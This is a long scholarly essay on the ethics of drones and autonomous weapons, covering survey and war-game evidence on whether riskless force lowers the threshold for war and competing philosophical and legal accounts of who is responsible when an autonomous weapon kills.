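A ruler who wants to start an unjust war, or shoot protesters, needs people willing to do it. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev and planned to storm the Russian parliament. Officers of Alpha, the KGB's special forces unit, balked at the assault, and the coup collapsed. If the plotters had controlled the command system of an army of machines, they would not have needed the officers' cooperation.

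However, a soldier's refusal often fails to stop an order from being carried out. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, the general commanding China's 38th Army, refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing. The authorities removed and later imprisoned him, and other officers carried out the crackdown. Soldiers may also disobey good orders. The independence that lets troops refuse to burn down a village also lets them loot it against their commander's instructions, whereas a machine would do neither unless someone told it to.

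Soldiers who can refuse to fire are a check on their ruler, and moving them out of danger doesn't take away that ability. A drone operator in Nevada can refuse as easily as a rifleman in Kabul. Remote weapons may nevertheless weaken the check, because a ruler could choose a few hundred loyal operators where he once needed a division of conscripts. Autonomous weapons would go further by removing humans from the firing decision, leaving no operator to refuse. Technicians would still have to maintain and load the weapons, but they can do so without knowing whom the weapons will kill.

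Arkin's ethical governor can block an unlawful shot, but it is not a reliable substitute for a person's refusal, because whoever controls the software can loosen its rules or remove it. A ruler cannot change a general's conscience in the same way, although he can replace the general. The objection is therefore strongest in dictatorships and attempted coups, where courts and legislatures are least able to stop the person giving the orders.

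### What the public will support

The threshold argument holds only if lower risk makes the public or its leaders more willing to use force, leaders act on that willingness, and their actions lead to more wars than would otherwise have happened. Researchers have studied the effect on public opinion more closely than the other steps.

Walsh and Schulzke showed Americans a mock news story about al-Qaeda training camps in Yemen. They randomly varied whether the United States planned to attack with drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers. The drone version stated that no American personnel would be at risk. Readers rated the plan on a seven-point scale, from definitely not attacking to definitely attacking. The polling firm YouGov recruited a representative sample of 1,000 adults, and another 1,202 people took the same test through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online labour market.

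Using drones instead of paratroopers increased support modestly. In the representative sample, the odds that a respondent would give the plan the strongest support were 28 per cent lower when it used paratroopers, after adjusting for characteristics such as age and party. Respondents expected far fewer American casualties from a drone strike but thought it no more likely to succeed, which suggests that concern for the soldiers explains the difference.

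Support for the attack was not statistically significantly higher with drones than with crewed aircraft in either sample. The comparison matters because a president without drones could often send jets. Walsh and Schulzke think Americans already regard bombing as fairly safe, after decades in which their pilots rarely faced an enemy able to shoot them down. The public's reluctance to lose soldiers was therefore a weak restraint on air attacks even before drones. Many respondents also supported the attack when it involved paratroopers, so the risk of casualties was hardly decisive.

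A second experiment tested moral hazard more directly. Respondents read that American forces might help Iraqi troops defend a bridge against militants, again by drone, crewed aircraft or ground troops. Half read that alternatives, such as flying in more Iraqi soldiers, would probably work, and the other half read that they would probably fail. Good alternatives reduced support for all three kinds of attack, generally by 10 to 20 per cent. If riskless force made people careless, the alternatives should have made no difference to those who read about drones.

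This was a demanding test for the critics, whose argument does not require drones to make people completely indifferent to peaceful options. The alternatives reduced support for drone strikes slightly less than support for ground attacks. The difference was well within the statistical error, so the experiment is consistent with either no moral hazard or a little.

Later work casts doubt even on the modest advantage over ground troops. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, noted that leaders may choose drones for conflicts in which ground troops would be in unusual danger. Respondents who are told only which weapon the government chose may therefore infer other things about the conflict and respond to those. In three new experiments, McDonald and Walsh led respondents to believe that the weather had determined the choice. Support then did not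 differ between drones and ground troops. This is a problem for the threshold argument, because ground troops still risk death when the weather is the reason for sending them.

Research on autonomous weapons has only begun to address the same question. In an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, Ondřej Rosendorf and colleagues varied what people read about the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk, and the kind of enemy made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were the most supportive overall. The experiment measured approval of the weapon, which people can give without wanting more wars.

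Three survey experiments in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) bear more directly on the threshold for using force. They varied the level of autonomy and measured Americans' support for using force, trust in the systems, and blame of drone operators for mistakes that killed civilians. Since remote control already gives soldiers nearly all the safety that autonomy could, any further rise in support would need an explanation other than soldiers' safety, such as a belief that the machine shoots better.

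### What leaders do when they lose a machine

*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites experiments by Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo in which members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use military force when the public favoured it, because they feared the political consequences of defying voters. But leaders also start and continue unpopular wars. George W. Bush kept troops in Iraq long after most Americans had turned against the war.

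Drones may also affect what leaders do during a crisis. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed rebels backed by Turkey in Syria. After Iran destroyed an American naval drone worth $130 million in 2019, Donald Trump said, "We had nobody in the drone." His government responded with a cyberattack.

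The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested this pattern with war games, which he describes in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). Twenty-eight people with military experience formed seven teams and had half an hour to plan the American response to a crisis between two invented countries, Dakastan and Katunia. Katunia had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four randomly chosen teams learned that it was an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three that it was a crewed plane whose four crew members had died.

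All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whichever aircraft they lost, chance would have put all three in the crewed-aircraft group only once in 35 times. An officer on one drone team asked, "Where do you bury the survivors?", and his team agreed that it was "not going to war over a Predator". On a team that had lost a crew, an army colonel said that "the gloves are off".

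The drone teams still worried about looking weak. They proposed diplomatic protests, sanctions, fighter escorts and further flights near the border. In the crewed games, two teams also wanted to send troops into Katunia to recover the bodies.

Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American military officers, giving them a similar scenario and asking them to choose among five responses, from doing nothing to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

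The games are good evidence that replacing a crewed aircraft with a drone can keep a particular incident from escalating. They are weaker evidence about presidents, who did not take part, and weaker still about the decision to start a war, because they began after the aircraft had gone down. A government may send drones on flights for which it would never have risked a pilot, and Lin-Greenberg found evidence in another game that its rival may shoot at them more readily.

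An increase in the number of missions can cancel out a lower risk of escalation from each one. If a government flies four times as many missions because nobody is on board, and each is a quarter as likely to lead to serious fighting, the overall risk stays the same. MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quotes Lin-Greenberg as writing that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun expect drones to make major wars less likely and small wars much easier, which is consistent with the war games but goes well beyond what they showed.

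### What would show that safer soldiers mean more wars

None of these studies measures how often states go to war. To test whether lower risk to soldiers makes war more likely, researchers would need to compare how often leaders used force in similar disputes with and without a low-risk way to attack. They would have to include disputes in which leaders considered force and rejected it, since a list of wars omits every case in which fear of casualties prevented one. They would also need to know whether each drone strike replaced another kind of attack or was one that would not otherwise have happened.

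A government that expects to fight is more likely to buy drones, so drone owners might fight more even if the drones had no effect. The United States expanded its drone fleet while it was pursuing al-Qaeda after the attacks of September 2001. It carried out hundreds of drone strikes, most of them in Pakistan's tribal areas, but it is hard to tell how many happened because it had the new technology and how many because it had a new enemy. The best comparison would be between states whose access to drones differed for reasons unrelated to their disputes, such as a supplier changing an export rule for commercial reasons.

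Wars are also too rare for small effects to show. Suppose that a new war between states normally begins every two years on average, and that drones raise that rate by a fifth. Over fifteen years, there would be nine wars on average instead of seven or eight. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of two or three. Smaller uses of force are more common and would make a better test, but governments often keep them secret, and a drone shot down over a border may never appear in public records.

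The most useful evidence about a particular decision would be what leaders said when they chose between a drone, a crewed aircraft, a raid and doing nothing. Minutes and staff papers may show whether they held back because of the risk to soldiers, but governments usually keep these records closed for decades.

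## Who is responsible when no human pulls the trigger

Most objections to war without risk apply even when a person fires every shot, but another arises only when people let a machine choose the victim. If a drone operator kills a family by mistake, investigators can ask her what she saw and why she fired. If an autonomous weapon kills them, people built it, bought it and sent it out, but none of them chose to attack that family. Some philosophers conclude that nobody could fairly be blamed and that this alone makes such weapons wrong to use.

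### Sparrow's argument

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, gave this objection its best-known form. His argument runs as follows:

1. An army fights justly only if people can hold someone morally responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. It is therefore wrong to use a weapon whose nature typically leaves nobody responsible for its killings.
3. When an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it, the candidates for responsibility are the people who programmed it, the officer who sent it and the machine itself.
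4. None of these can fairly bear the responsibility.
5. It is therefore wrong to use autonomous weapons.

Sparrow defends the first premise mainly as a matter of respect. He argues that an army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that the relatives of the dead deserve to know who was responsible and why. He also makes the practical point that courts cannot prosecute war crimes if they cannot identify the criminals. He accepts that freak accidents sometimes leave nobody responsible, so the second premise rules out only weapons that typically leave nobody responsible for the deaths they cause.

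He thinks anti-personnel mines fail this test, because nobody who uses them takes responsibility for who dies. The example is awkward for him because someone can be responsible for a death without having picked the victim. People readily blame an army that mines the path to a village well, even though no soldier chose which villager would step on the mine.

To test who could be held responsible, Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that finds a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are clearly trying to surrender. The aircraft deliberately bombs them, an act for which a human pilot would face trial. It understands the situation and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or that it wants revenge for other robots. It has not malfunctioned or misread its orders.

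The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but Sparrow gives two reasons why they might not be to blame. They may have warned the buyers that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, in which case the buyers took on that risk. And a machine that learns from experience may act on what it has learned rather than on what its programmers wrote. Blaming the programmers would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

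Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders a barrage knows that some shells will miss, and is held responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow accepts this comparison for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But the aircraft in his example hit a target it had chosen itself, and the officer's orders influenced that choice without determining it. The more freely the machine chooses, the less fair he thinks it is to punish the officer.

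The remaining candidate is the aircraft itself. People could hold it responsible only if they could punish it, and Sparrow thinks punishment must make the offender suffer. Damaging the aircraft or switching it off would count as punishment only if it suffered in a way that would make people feel they had wronged it if it later proved innocent. A machine that could suffer like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would only replace one possible victim with another.

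Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes enough of his own choices that the adults do not fully control him, but he does not understand enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow expects advanced weapons to remain in this position for the foreseeable future. An army could still punish the officer, but Sparrow considers this unjust because the officer could not control what the weapon did. He also thinks it would be unjust to the victims if nobody were held responsible.

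### Machines that learn

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 to describe a problem with machines that learn. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine sets the rules it works by, so an operator who follows the manual knows what it will do. If it does something else, the manufacturer is probably at fault. A learning machine changes its own rules in response to data, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can reliably predict its behaviour. Matthias argued that responsibility requires knowledge and control, so society would have to give up either learning machines or the practice of holding people responsible for what the machines do.

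Engineers build software that recognises vehicles by giving a program thousands of labelled pictures, and the program adjusts millions of internal numbers until its own labels mostly match. They don't write a rule that defines a military truck, and nobody can tell from the numbers how the program will label a vehicle unlike any in the pictures. If most of the military trucks in the pictures had canvas covers, the program might mistake a farm lorry under a tarpaulin for a military truck. Engineers may discover this only by testing the program on farm lorries.

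An army can solve part of the problem by preventing the program from learning after its final tests, so that the army uses the same version it tested. The program may still make mistakes that nobody foresaw. But Matthias's choice is too stark, because people can know that a machine will make mistakes without knowing which ones. A man who lets a vicious dog loose in a playground cannot predict which child it will bite, but nobody accepts that as an excuse. If engineers know that their software mislabels one lorry in 200, an officer should consider that error rate before using the software near a farm.

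### Weapons without ends of their own

Unlike Sparrow's aircraft, weapons in service do not form and revise their own values. The Harpy attacks enemy radars because people built it to do so. Sparrow himself wrote that existing weapons of this type raise no ethical questions beyond those raised by other long-range weapons. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, concluded that his argument did not apply to any military robot that then existed, because people could answer for programming it or switching it on.

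Simpson and Müller suggest that the dividing line is whether a system can decide on its own ends. A machine that cannot do this may perform calculations that resemble weighing reasons, but its programmers have set its goals and it cannot revise them. If such a weapon bombed surrendering soldiers, it would probably be because its software had missed the white flag or because nobody had designed it to look for one. In the second case, people decided to send a weapon that could not recognise surrender into a place where soldiers might surrender, and they can answer for that. *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) adds that the horror may come from weapons that do exactly what their operators intended.

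Simpson and Müller doubt that Sparrow's argument works even for a machine with some ends of its own. They point to Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and forced them to fight. Kony is plainly responsible for the killings those children committed, because he armed them and led them into attacks where unjust killings were likely. They contrast this with the 1993 murder of the toddler James Bulger by two ten-year-old boys in England. If the boys' parents could not have foreseen the murder, perhaps nobody was fully responsible. An officer who arms a machine and sends it into battle is much more like Kony than like those parents.

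This seems a good answer when the officer was reckless or negligent. It does not settle who should take the blame when a careful officer sends a well-tested weapon against a legitimate target and it kills the wrong people. Present weapons are likely to raise this second case, which is closer to Matthias's worry than to Sparrow's.

### Four kinds of gap

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that the term "responsibility gap" covers four separate problems. The first is a gap in culpability, or blame. When an autonomous drone kills a family on a farm road, everyone involved may have a legitimate excuse. If such excuses are common, designers and officers have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation.

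There may also be a gap in explanation. People normally expect others to be able to give reasons for what they did. An officer who can say only that software rated a lorry 95 per cent likely to be military has not explained much. Similarly, a doctor may be unable to explain a diagnosis that came from software. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci treat public officials' duty to explain themselves as a separate matter. A defence minister might fail in that duty because a contractor keeps its software secret, even if the contractor's engineers know exactly what went wrong.

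The last gap arises before anyone dies, when people who design, buy or use a weapon do not recognise their duty to prevent it from doing harm, or lack the skill or motivation to fulfil that duty. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of soldiers who know they must obey the law of war but use a new weapon illegally because they have had too little training or their superiors pressured them.

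A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others. Recordings of the drone's sensor data could explain the attack without showing that anyone deserves blame, and a court could convict the captain without the family's relatives learning why the drone fired. The distinction also weakens Sparrow's first premise, which he supports partly by arguing that relatives deserve an explanation. An army might be able to give them one even if nobody was at fault.

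Santoni de Sio and Mecacci attribute gaps in responsibility to organisations as well as machines. Large organisations have long caused harm through many small decisions, each excusable. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Software involves more people, including those who collected and labelled its data, and makes their work harder to inspect.

### A publicly set tolerance for error

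Simpson and Müller reject Sparrow's first premise. They think an army can fight justly even if some deaths are nobody's fault, provided it meets a public standard for how often its weapons may go wrong. They draw an analogy with bridges. An engineer who puts too much sand in the concrete is to blame if the bridge collapses, as is a driver who takes a seven-ton truck across a bridge marked for five tons. But perhaps nobody is to blame if a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years sweeps away a well-built bridge, because the money for a stronger one would have done more good elsewhere.

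Under one proposal, the government would set a tolerance level, the reliability that an autonomous weapon must achieve, and test designs against it. Engineers would have to build to that standard, and commanders would have to use the weapon only in the conditions for which it was approved. Anyone who failed in these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If they all did their part and the weapon still killed a civilian, nobody would be to blame.

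A single death may not show whether a weapon is reliable enough. Suppose a malaria drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. One patient's hallucinations do not show that the drug has exceeded that limit, because that depends on what happened to everyone else who took it. The company may still owe the patient compensation, even though it did nothing wrong by selling a valuable drug. Similarly, Simpson and Müller's account allows a dead civilian's family to be compensated without anyone being found at fault.

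They set two conditions for the tolerance level. The weapon must expose enemy civilians to less risk of unjust death than an all-human force would, and that risk must be as low as technology can feasibly make it. Suppose an all-human force would wrongly kill 40 people in a district, and a force with autonomous weapons would kill 30. The weapons meet the first condition, but if a better sensor could feasibly reduce the number to 20, they fail the second until the army installs it.

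The conditions are meant to ensure fairness as well as safety. Simpson and Müller borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk and leaves 20 deaths. Another cuts deaths to 11 by making one million people five times as likely to die as before. Simpson and Müller object to the second policy because it endangers some people for the benefit of others.

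An autonomous weapon could remove the risk to one side's soldiers and reduce the risk to the other side's civilians. The soldiers would gain more, but nobody in either group would be worse off. Simpson and Müller compare this to a dam above a village that often floods. The dam might burst, but the villagers have good reason to accept this new danger if they are less likely to drown than before.

It is hard to know whether a weapon meets the standard. To be 95 per cent confident that it attacks civilians in fewer than one engagement in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 trials without such a mistake. The result would apply only to conditions like those in the trials, and an enemy has good reason to change them, for example by moving ammunition in farm lorries. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Simpson and Müller's solution close to question-begging, because the dispute is about whether anyone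 can set reasonable standards of care for learning systems, as engineers do for bridges.

Who sets the level also matters, because the civilians at risk usually live in another country and have no vote in the one that owns the weapon. Simpson and Müller want international organisations to hold badly governed states to account if their weapons break the laws of war, but they do not explain how these organisations would make a powerful state comply. An all-human army is also a fairly easy standard to beat if it includes frightened soldiers at checkpoints. The second condition should rule out an autonomous weapon wherever leaving a remote operator in control is feasible and would be safer for civilians.

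### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens keep Sparrow's first premise and look for someone else to hold responsible. They propose that a president or senior general agree beforehand to take the blame and punishment for whatever a country's autonomous weapons do. Accepting this "blank check" responsibility would be a condition of holding the office, but nobody would have to take the office. Sparrow thought it unfair to punish officers for choices they did not control. Champagne and Tonkens reply that it is fair if the officers freely accepted the risk.

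Champagne and Tonkens compare a person who signs to accept responsibility for what the weapons do to a ship's captain, who answers for the crew's conduct as part of the job. They expect this to make people careful, since a general who will be punished for a massacre has a strong reason to have the weapons tested. If nobody is willing to sign, they think the army should not use the weapons. A critic might say that after each disaster someone else would sign and the killing would continue. Champagne and Tonkens think that becomes less likely as people see what happened to earlier signatories. They do not endorse the weapons.

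The weakness is that agreeing to be punished does not make someone guilty. If a father volunteered to serve his daughter's prison sentence and the court accepted, it would punish an innocent man and let the offender go. Champagne and Tonkens deny that blame needs a causal link to the act, since people can create the link by agreement. But the general seems more reasonable to blame than the father because she also let the army use the weapons. If so, that decision justifies the blame more than her signature. The same explanation fits the ship's captain, because he can train and discipline the crew.

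*Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes a more specific document, called an advance control directive, in which a commander would set out beforehand what the weapon may do and in what circumstances. It resembles the directives in which patients record what treatment they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. Unlike an unlimited authorisation, it would show what the commander had decided. It would help less with a death caused by circumstances that nobody had thought to write down.

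### The commander's control over the launch

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) disputes the claim that the commander had no control. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if some order of hers would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and it would not happen without the order. Suppose an officer tells a drone to patrol a region and attack military trucks. She controls whether the drone might bomb anything at all, because without her order it would stay on the ground. She does not control whether it bombs one particular truck, since it might have found another if the wind had been different.

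He illustrates this with a killer who has two captives and a machine that will kill one of them at random. The killer switches it on and the first captive dies. The killer had no control over which captive died, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. He is responsible because he controlled whether one of them would die.

Unlike the killer, the officer may not have evil intentions, so Himmelreich adds a case about a mountain rescue. A climber will die without help, and the head of the rescue team sends rangers, although everyone knows the attempt is dangerous. The climber and one of the rangers die. The head of the team has to answer for the decision, and perhaps apologise to the ranger's family, even if the decision was right and nobody should blame him.

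Himmelreich has the best answer to the claim that nobody is responsible. His argument does not require anyone to sign anything, and it works whether the machine is simple or sophisticated. It also fits military practice, since US Army policy makes commanders responsible for everything their command does or fails to do. But he does not claim that control is enough for responsibility. A commander must usually also have known, or been in a position to know, what she was risking. If testers told her that the drone made one mistake in 10,000 attacks and the true figure was one in 50, much of the responsibility shifts to the testers.

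Himmelreich's account also provides less than Sparrow wanted, which was someone to put on trial. Under it, a careful officer may only have to explain the risk she took. Suppose two captains send identical drones on identical patrols, and one drone kills a family while the other returns without firing. Both captains took the same risk, so in this respect they have the same thing to answer for, though the family's relatives may feel that this misses the point.

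In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke (2013) would divide responsibility among the weapon's creators and the military and civilian superiors who control its use. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) also suggests that responsibility may be collective. This is more realistic than looking for a single culprit when hundreds of people contributed to the weapon. But when so many people share the blame, each may feel too little of it to behave differently. Riesen welcomed sharing responsibility because it would spare soldiers distress, but soldiers who expect less distress might also be less careful.

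### What criminal law can reach

International criminal law deals mainly with people who meant to do wrong or knew they were doing it. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to attack civilians intentionally or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. An officer who sends an autonomous weapon to massacre villagers is as guilty as one who sends riflemen. But an officer who honestly expects the weapon to hit ammunition trucks has probably committed neither crime if it kills civilians instead, even if he was careless. Some courts have required less proof of intent. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, for example, accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians.

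Command responsibility allows courts to convict commanders of crimes they did not order. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable only if he had effective control over the forces that committed the crime, knew about it or should have known under the circumstances, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it or to have the offenders investigated. A colonel who hears that his men are shooting prisoners and does nothing can be guilty even though he never fired or told anyone to fire.

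This rule does not easily apply when the subordinate is a machine. A war crime requires a guilty mind, which a drone does not have. If the subordinate commits no crime, the commander has not failed to prevent or punish one. He also could not court-martial the drone, though he could ground it or have its software corrected. A legislature could close this loophole by treating a machine's unlawful attack as if a soldier had carried it out. John Danaher discusses other doctrines that courts might adapt in IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, which draws on a survey by the legal scholar Neha Jain.

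A commander is more likely to be convicted if he had warning of the weapon's mistakes. Suppose a captain learns on Monday that his drone has attacked two grain lorries, and sends it over the same road on Tuesday without changing anything. A prosecutor would not need to treat the drone as a subordinate, because the captain himself knew what it was likely to do. Whether his knowledge amounts to intent or only recklessness would depend on how certain another mistake was.

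Command responsibility can also serve as a standard before an attack. In *Command Responsibility*, Miller (2021) uses it to define how much control people should have over autonomous weapons. According to *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), Miller holds that a responsible commander must understand a weapon's purpose, capabilities and limitations, and may have to supervise it more closely where there are many civilians. This standard would help with the duty to prevent harm, but it would not make a commander criminally liable for reasonably accepting a small risk they understood, even if harm resulted.

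### When the state pays

A state can be responsible under international law even if no individual is guilty. It answers for the conduct of its armed forces and must make reparation if they break the law of war. That conduct includes launching an autonomous weapon, so a government cannot escape responsibility by saying that the machine picked the target.

A state owes reparation only if it broke a rule, and an attack that kills civilians by reasonable mistake, after all feasible precautions, may not break any. Even when a state has broken a rule, victims have few ways to bring a claim. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by allowing its courts to hear claims over Nazi war crimes, even though nobody disputed the crimes. Armies sometimes pay bereaved families voluntarily, but they can refuse.

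In 2016 the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed a remedy she called "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligently injuring someone, for which the victim can claim damages. For some dangerous activities the law does not require negligence, so a company that uses explosives to clear rock may have to pay for a neighbour's cracked walls however careful it was. Crootof argued that autonomous weapons could do things that look like war crimes without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and that the states using them should be liable for the harm. In 2022 she extended the idea to civilian harm from any weapon, including harm from lawful attacks.

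This fits well with Simpson and Müller's account, because it compensates victims without falsely blaming anyone. It also gives the state a financial reason to buy safer weapons. But states would have to agree to it, and those with the most advanced weapons would expect to pay the most. A tribunal would have to work out whose drone killed a family on a front line where both armies fly hundreds. A rich government might also treat the payments as another cost of the war, which would leave Sparrow's complaint about respect for the dead unanswered.

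### One killing under each account

Suppose a captain sends an autonomous drone to attack military trucks in a ten-kilometre square of farmland for one hour. The software does not learn after delivery. In tests, one in 500 of its attacks was a mistake. Its engineers disclosed this rate, and the government approved it because remote operators made more mistakes. A general has signed a statement accepting responsibility for whatever such drones do. The captain follows the rules and has heard of no problems. The drone mistakes a lorry under a tarpaulin for an ammunition truck and kills a family of four.

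Whether the captain deserves blame depends on the account of responsibility. If he had known of an identical mistake the week before, he would deserve blame on nearly every account and might face prosecution.

| Account | Who answers for the deaths | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | The captain, as if a shell had gone astray, because the drone has no ends of its own | Whether anyone could fairly answer for a drone that did |
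| Matthias | Nobody, if no one could predict or control how the software would label the lorry | Whether knowing the error rate is knowledge enough |
| Santoni de Sio and Mecacci | Perhaps nobody is to blame, but officers and officials owe an explanation, and everyone involved had a duty to prevent harm | Whether anyone can explain the software's mistake |
| Simpson and Müller | Nobody is to blame if the drone met a proper tolerance level, though the family's relatives may be due compensation | Whether the tests resembled this farmland and a safer design was feasible |
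| Champagne and Tonkens | The general, who must accept punishment | Whether she deserves it |
| Himmelreich | The captain, for taking the risk | Whether he owes more than an explanation and an apology |
| Schulzke | The drone's creators and the captain's military and civilian superiors, along with the captain | How much each of them should bear |
| War crimes law | Nobody, because no one intended to kill civilians or knew that the drone would | How careless someone must be before a court convicts |
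| Command responsibility | Nobody, because the drone cannot commit a crime | Whether legislatures should extend the rule to machines |
| State responsibility | The state, but only if the attack broke the law, for example because the army neglected a feasible precaution | Where the relatives could bring a claim |
| Crootof's war torts | The state, which pays even if the attack was lawful under her 2022 proposal | Whether states would agree to pay |

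## The claim that a machine should never decide to kill

Suppose an autonomous drone finds an enemy rifleman walking alone between two trenches at night. It identifies him correctly, no civilians are nearby, and the law of war permits the attack. An officer has agreed to answer for whatever the drone does, so there is no responsibility gap. The drone kills him. Many people still feel that something has gone wrong, and several philosophers have tried to explain what it is.

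Their arguments are deontological, meaning they rule out some acts even when those acts would have the best results. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, require such an objection to hold even if autonomous weapons achieved a just aim with the fewest casualties among civilians and both armies. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons Put Human Dignity First* recommends basing the case for a ban more on an objection of this kind than on the danger to civilians. That seems prudent, since a case based on civilian deaths weakens whenever the machines improve.

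### Killing by something that cannot value a life

Christof Heyns, then the special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made the dignity argument in a 2013 report to the United Nations Human Rights Council. When he presented it, he warned of "mechanical slaughter" and asked states to stop developing lethal autonomous weapons, according to *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, by the disarmament group Article 36. Heyns accepted for the sake of argument that the weapons might obey the law and save lives on average. But he argued that if it is inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, no level of technical competence can justify using one, even against enemy fighters.

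Heyns believed that a human being must make the decision to kill and take responsibility for each death. He wrote that machines lack "morality and mortality". He observed that people let machines replace line umpires in sport but not decide court cases, and that most legal systems are reluctant even to try a defendant who is absent.

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) reached a similar conclusion from human rights law. He argues that states and soldiers have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has judged that force legitimate "in each and every case". He sees due process partly as a right to question whether a rule fits the circumstances and to appeal to human understanding, which a machine that merely applies the rule cannot offer.

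This argument is persuasive about courts and police, but it fits soldiers badly because they do not give their enemies a hearing. A sniper a kilometre away gives his target no chance to contest the decision. Neither shells nor mines can recognise their victims. Heyns accepted that the argument applies to mines and counted it among the reasons for banning them, although the campaign against them relied mainly on the civilians they maimed. Artillery is a harder case for him, because if it is enough that the gunner can grasp what a life is worth, it may be enough that the officer who launches a drone can.

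Heyns's better point was that human soldiers sometimes show more mercy than the law requires. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, declined to shoot an enemy who was running half-dressed along a trench and holding up his trousers. The law allowed the shot, and a machine built to meet the legal minimum would have fired. A commander could order a drone to spare such a man, but only by thinking of the case beforehand. However, replacing soldiers with machines would remove their cruelty as well as their mercy.

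### An agreement between soldiers

Skerker and colleagues try to explain why the rifleman himself would have a complaint. In their view, soldiers on opposing sides may kill each other because each has, in effect, given up the right not to be attacked by the other. Soldiers take on this liability with the job, without signing any agreement, because each army needs the same permission to defend its own people.

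Soldiers give up their right not to be killed only to others who can bear the same duties, which requires understanding what it means to take a life. A person learns this from having plans of his own and knowing that he will die. A machine has no such experience, so a soldier has not given it permission to kill him. An enemy officer cannot pass her own permission on to the machine either, just as an accountant whose client lets him read her financial records may not send them to another firm. A rifle does not raise this problem because the soldier firing it chooses the target.

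Because the agreement is hypothetical, it depends on what soldiers would reasonably accept. If drones recognised surrender more reliably than frightened infantrymen do, soldiers on both sides might prefer to face drones. The argument also focuses on volunteers, although many people who die in wars are conscripts. Even the intuition behind the argument is not universal, since one of the three philosophers admits that he does not find being killed by a robot worse than being killed by a terrorist.

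### What the people at risk would prefer

Suppose a village of 2,000 people lies in the path of an army. Each villager has a 3 in 1,000 chance of dying if the army sends soldiers and a 1 in 1,000 chance if it sends autonomous weapons. The weapons would probably save about four lives, and most villagers would presumably choose them. It seems strange to refuse them that choice for the sake of their dignity. The historian Brian Williams made a similar argument about remotely operated drones, reporting that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American strikes to the more destructive operations of the Pakistani army.

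Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, calls consent a "red herring". The villagers may have had no part in causing the war, and an army that makes them choose between robots and soldiers is coercing them. He thinks the argument is persuasive because of the number of lives saved, which does not settle what an army owes each person. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by pointing out that other soldiers kill three.

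Sparrow is right that the villagers' answer would not excuse the army for being there. But if the army is coming anyway, the villagers' preference is good evidence of how to treat them with respect, even if it falls short of consent. Someone who defends their dignity against their own wishes needs to explain whose interest that serves. This reply is weaker in the rifleman's case, because a more accurate weapon makes him more likely to die.

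### Sparrow's argument from respect

Sparrow builds his own argument on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1972 essay "War and Massacre". Nagel held that whatever someone deliberately does to another person, even in war, must be aimed at him as a person. A soldier who shoots an enemy rifleman because he is fighting is responding to what the rifleman is doing, but a soldier who shells the rifleman's home town to make him surrender is not responding to anything the townspeople are doing. Sparrow suggests that this relationship between killer and victim is missing when a drone selects the target, because in an important sense nobody decides that the particular person targeted should die.

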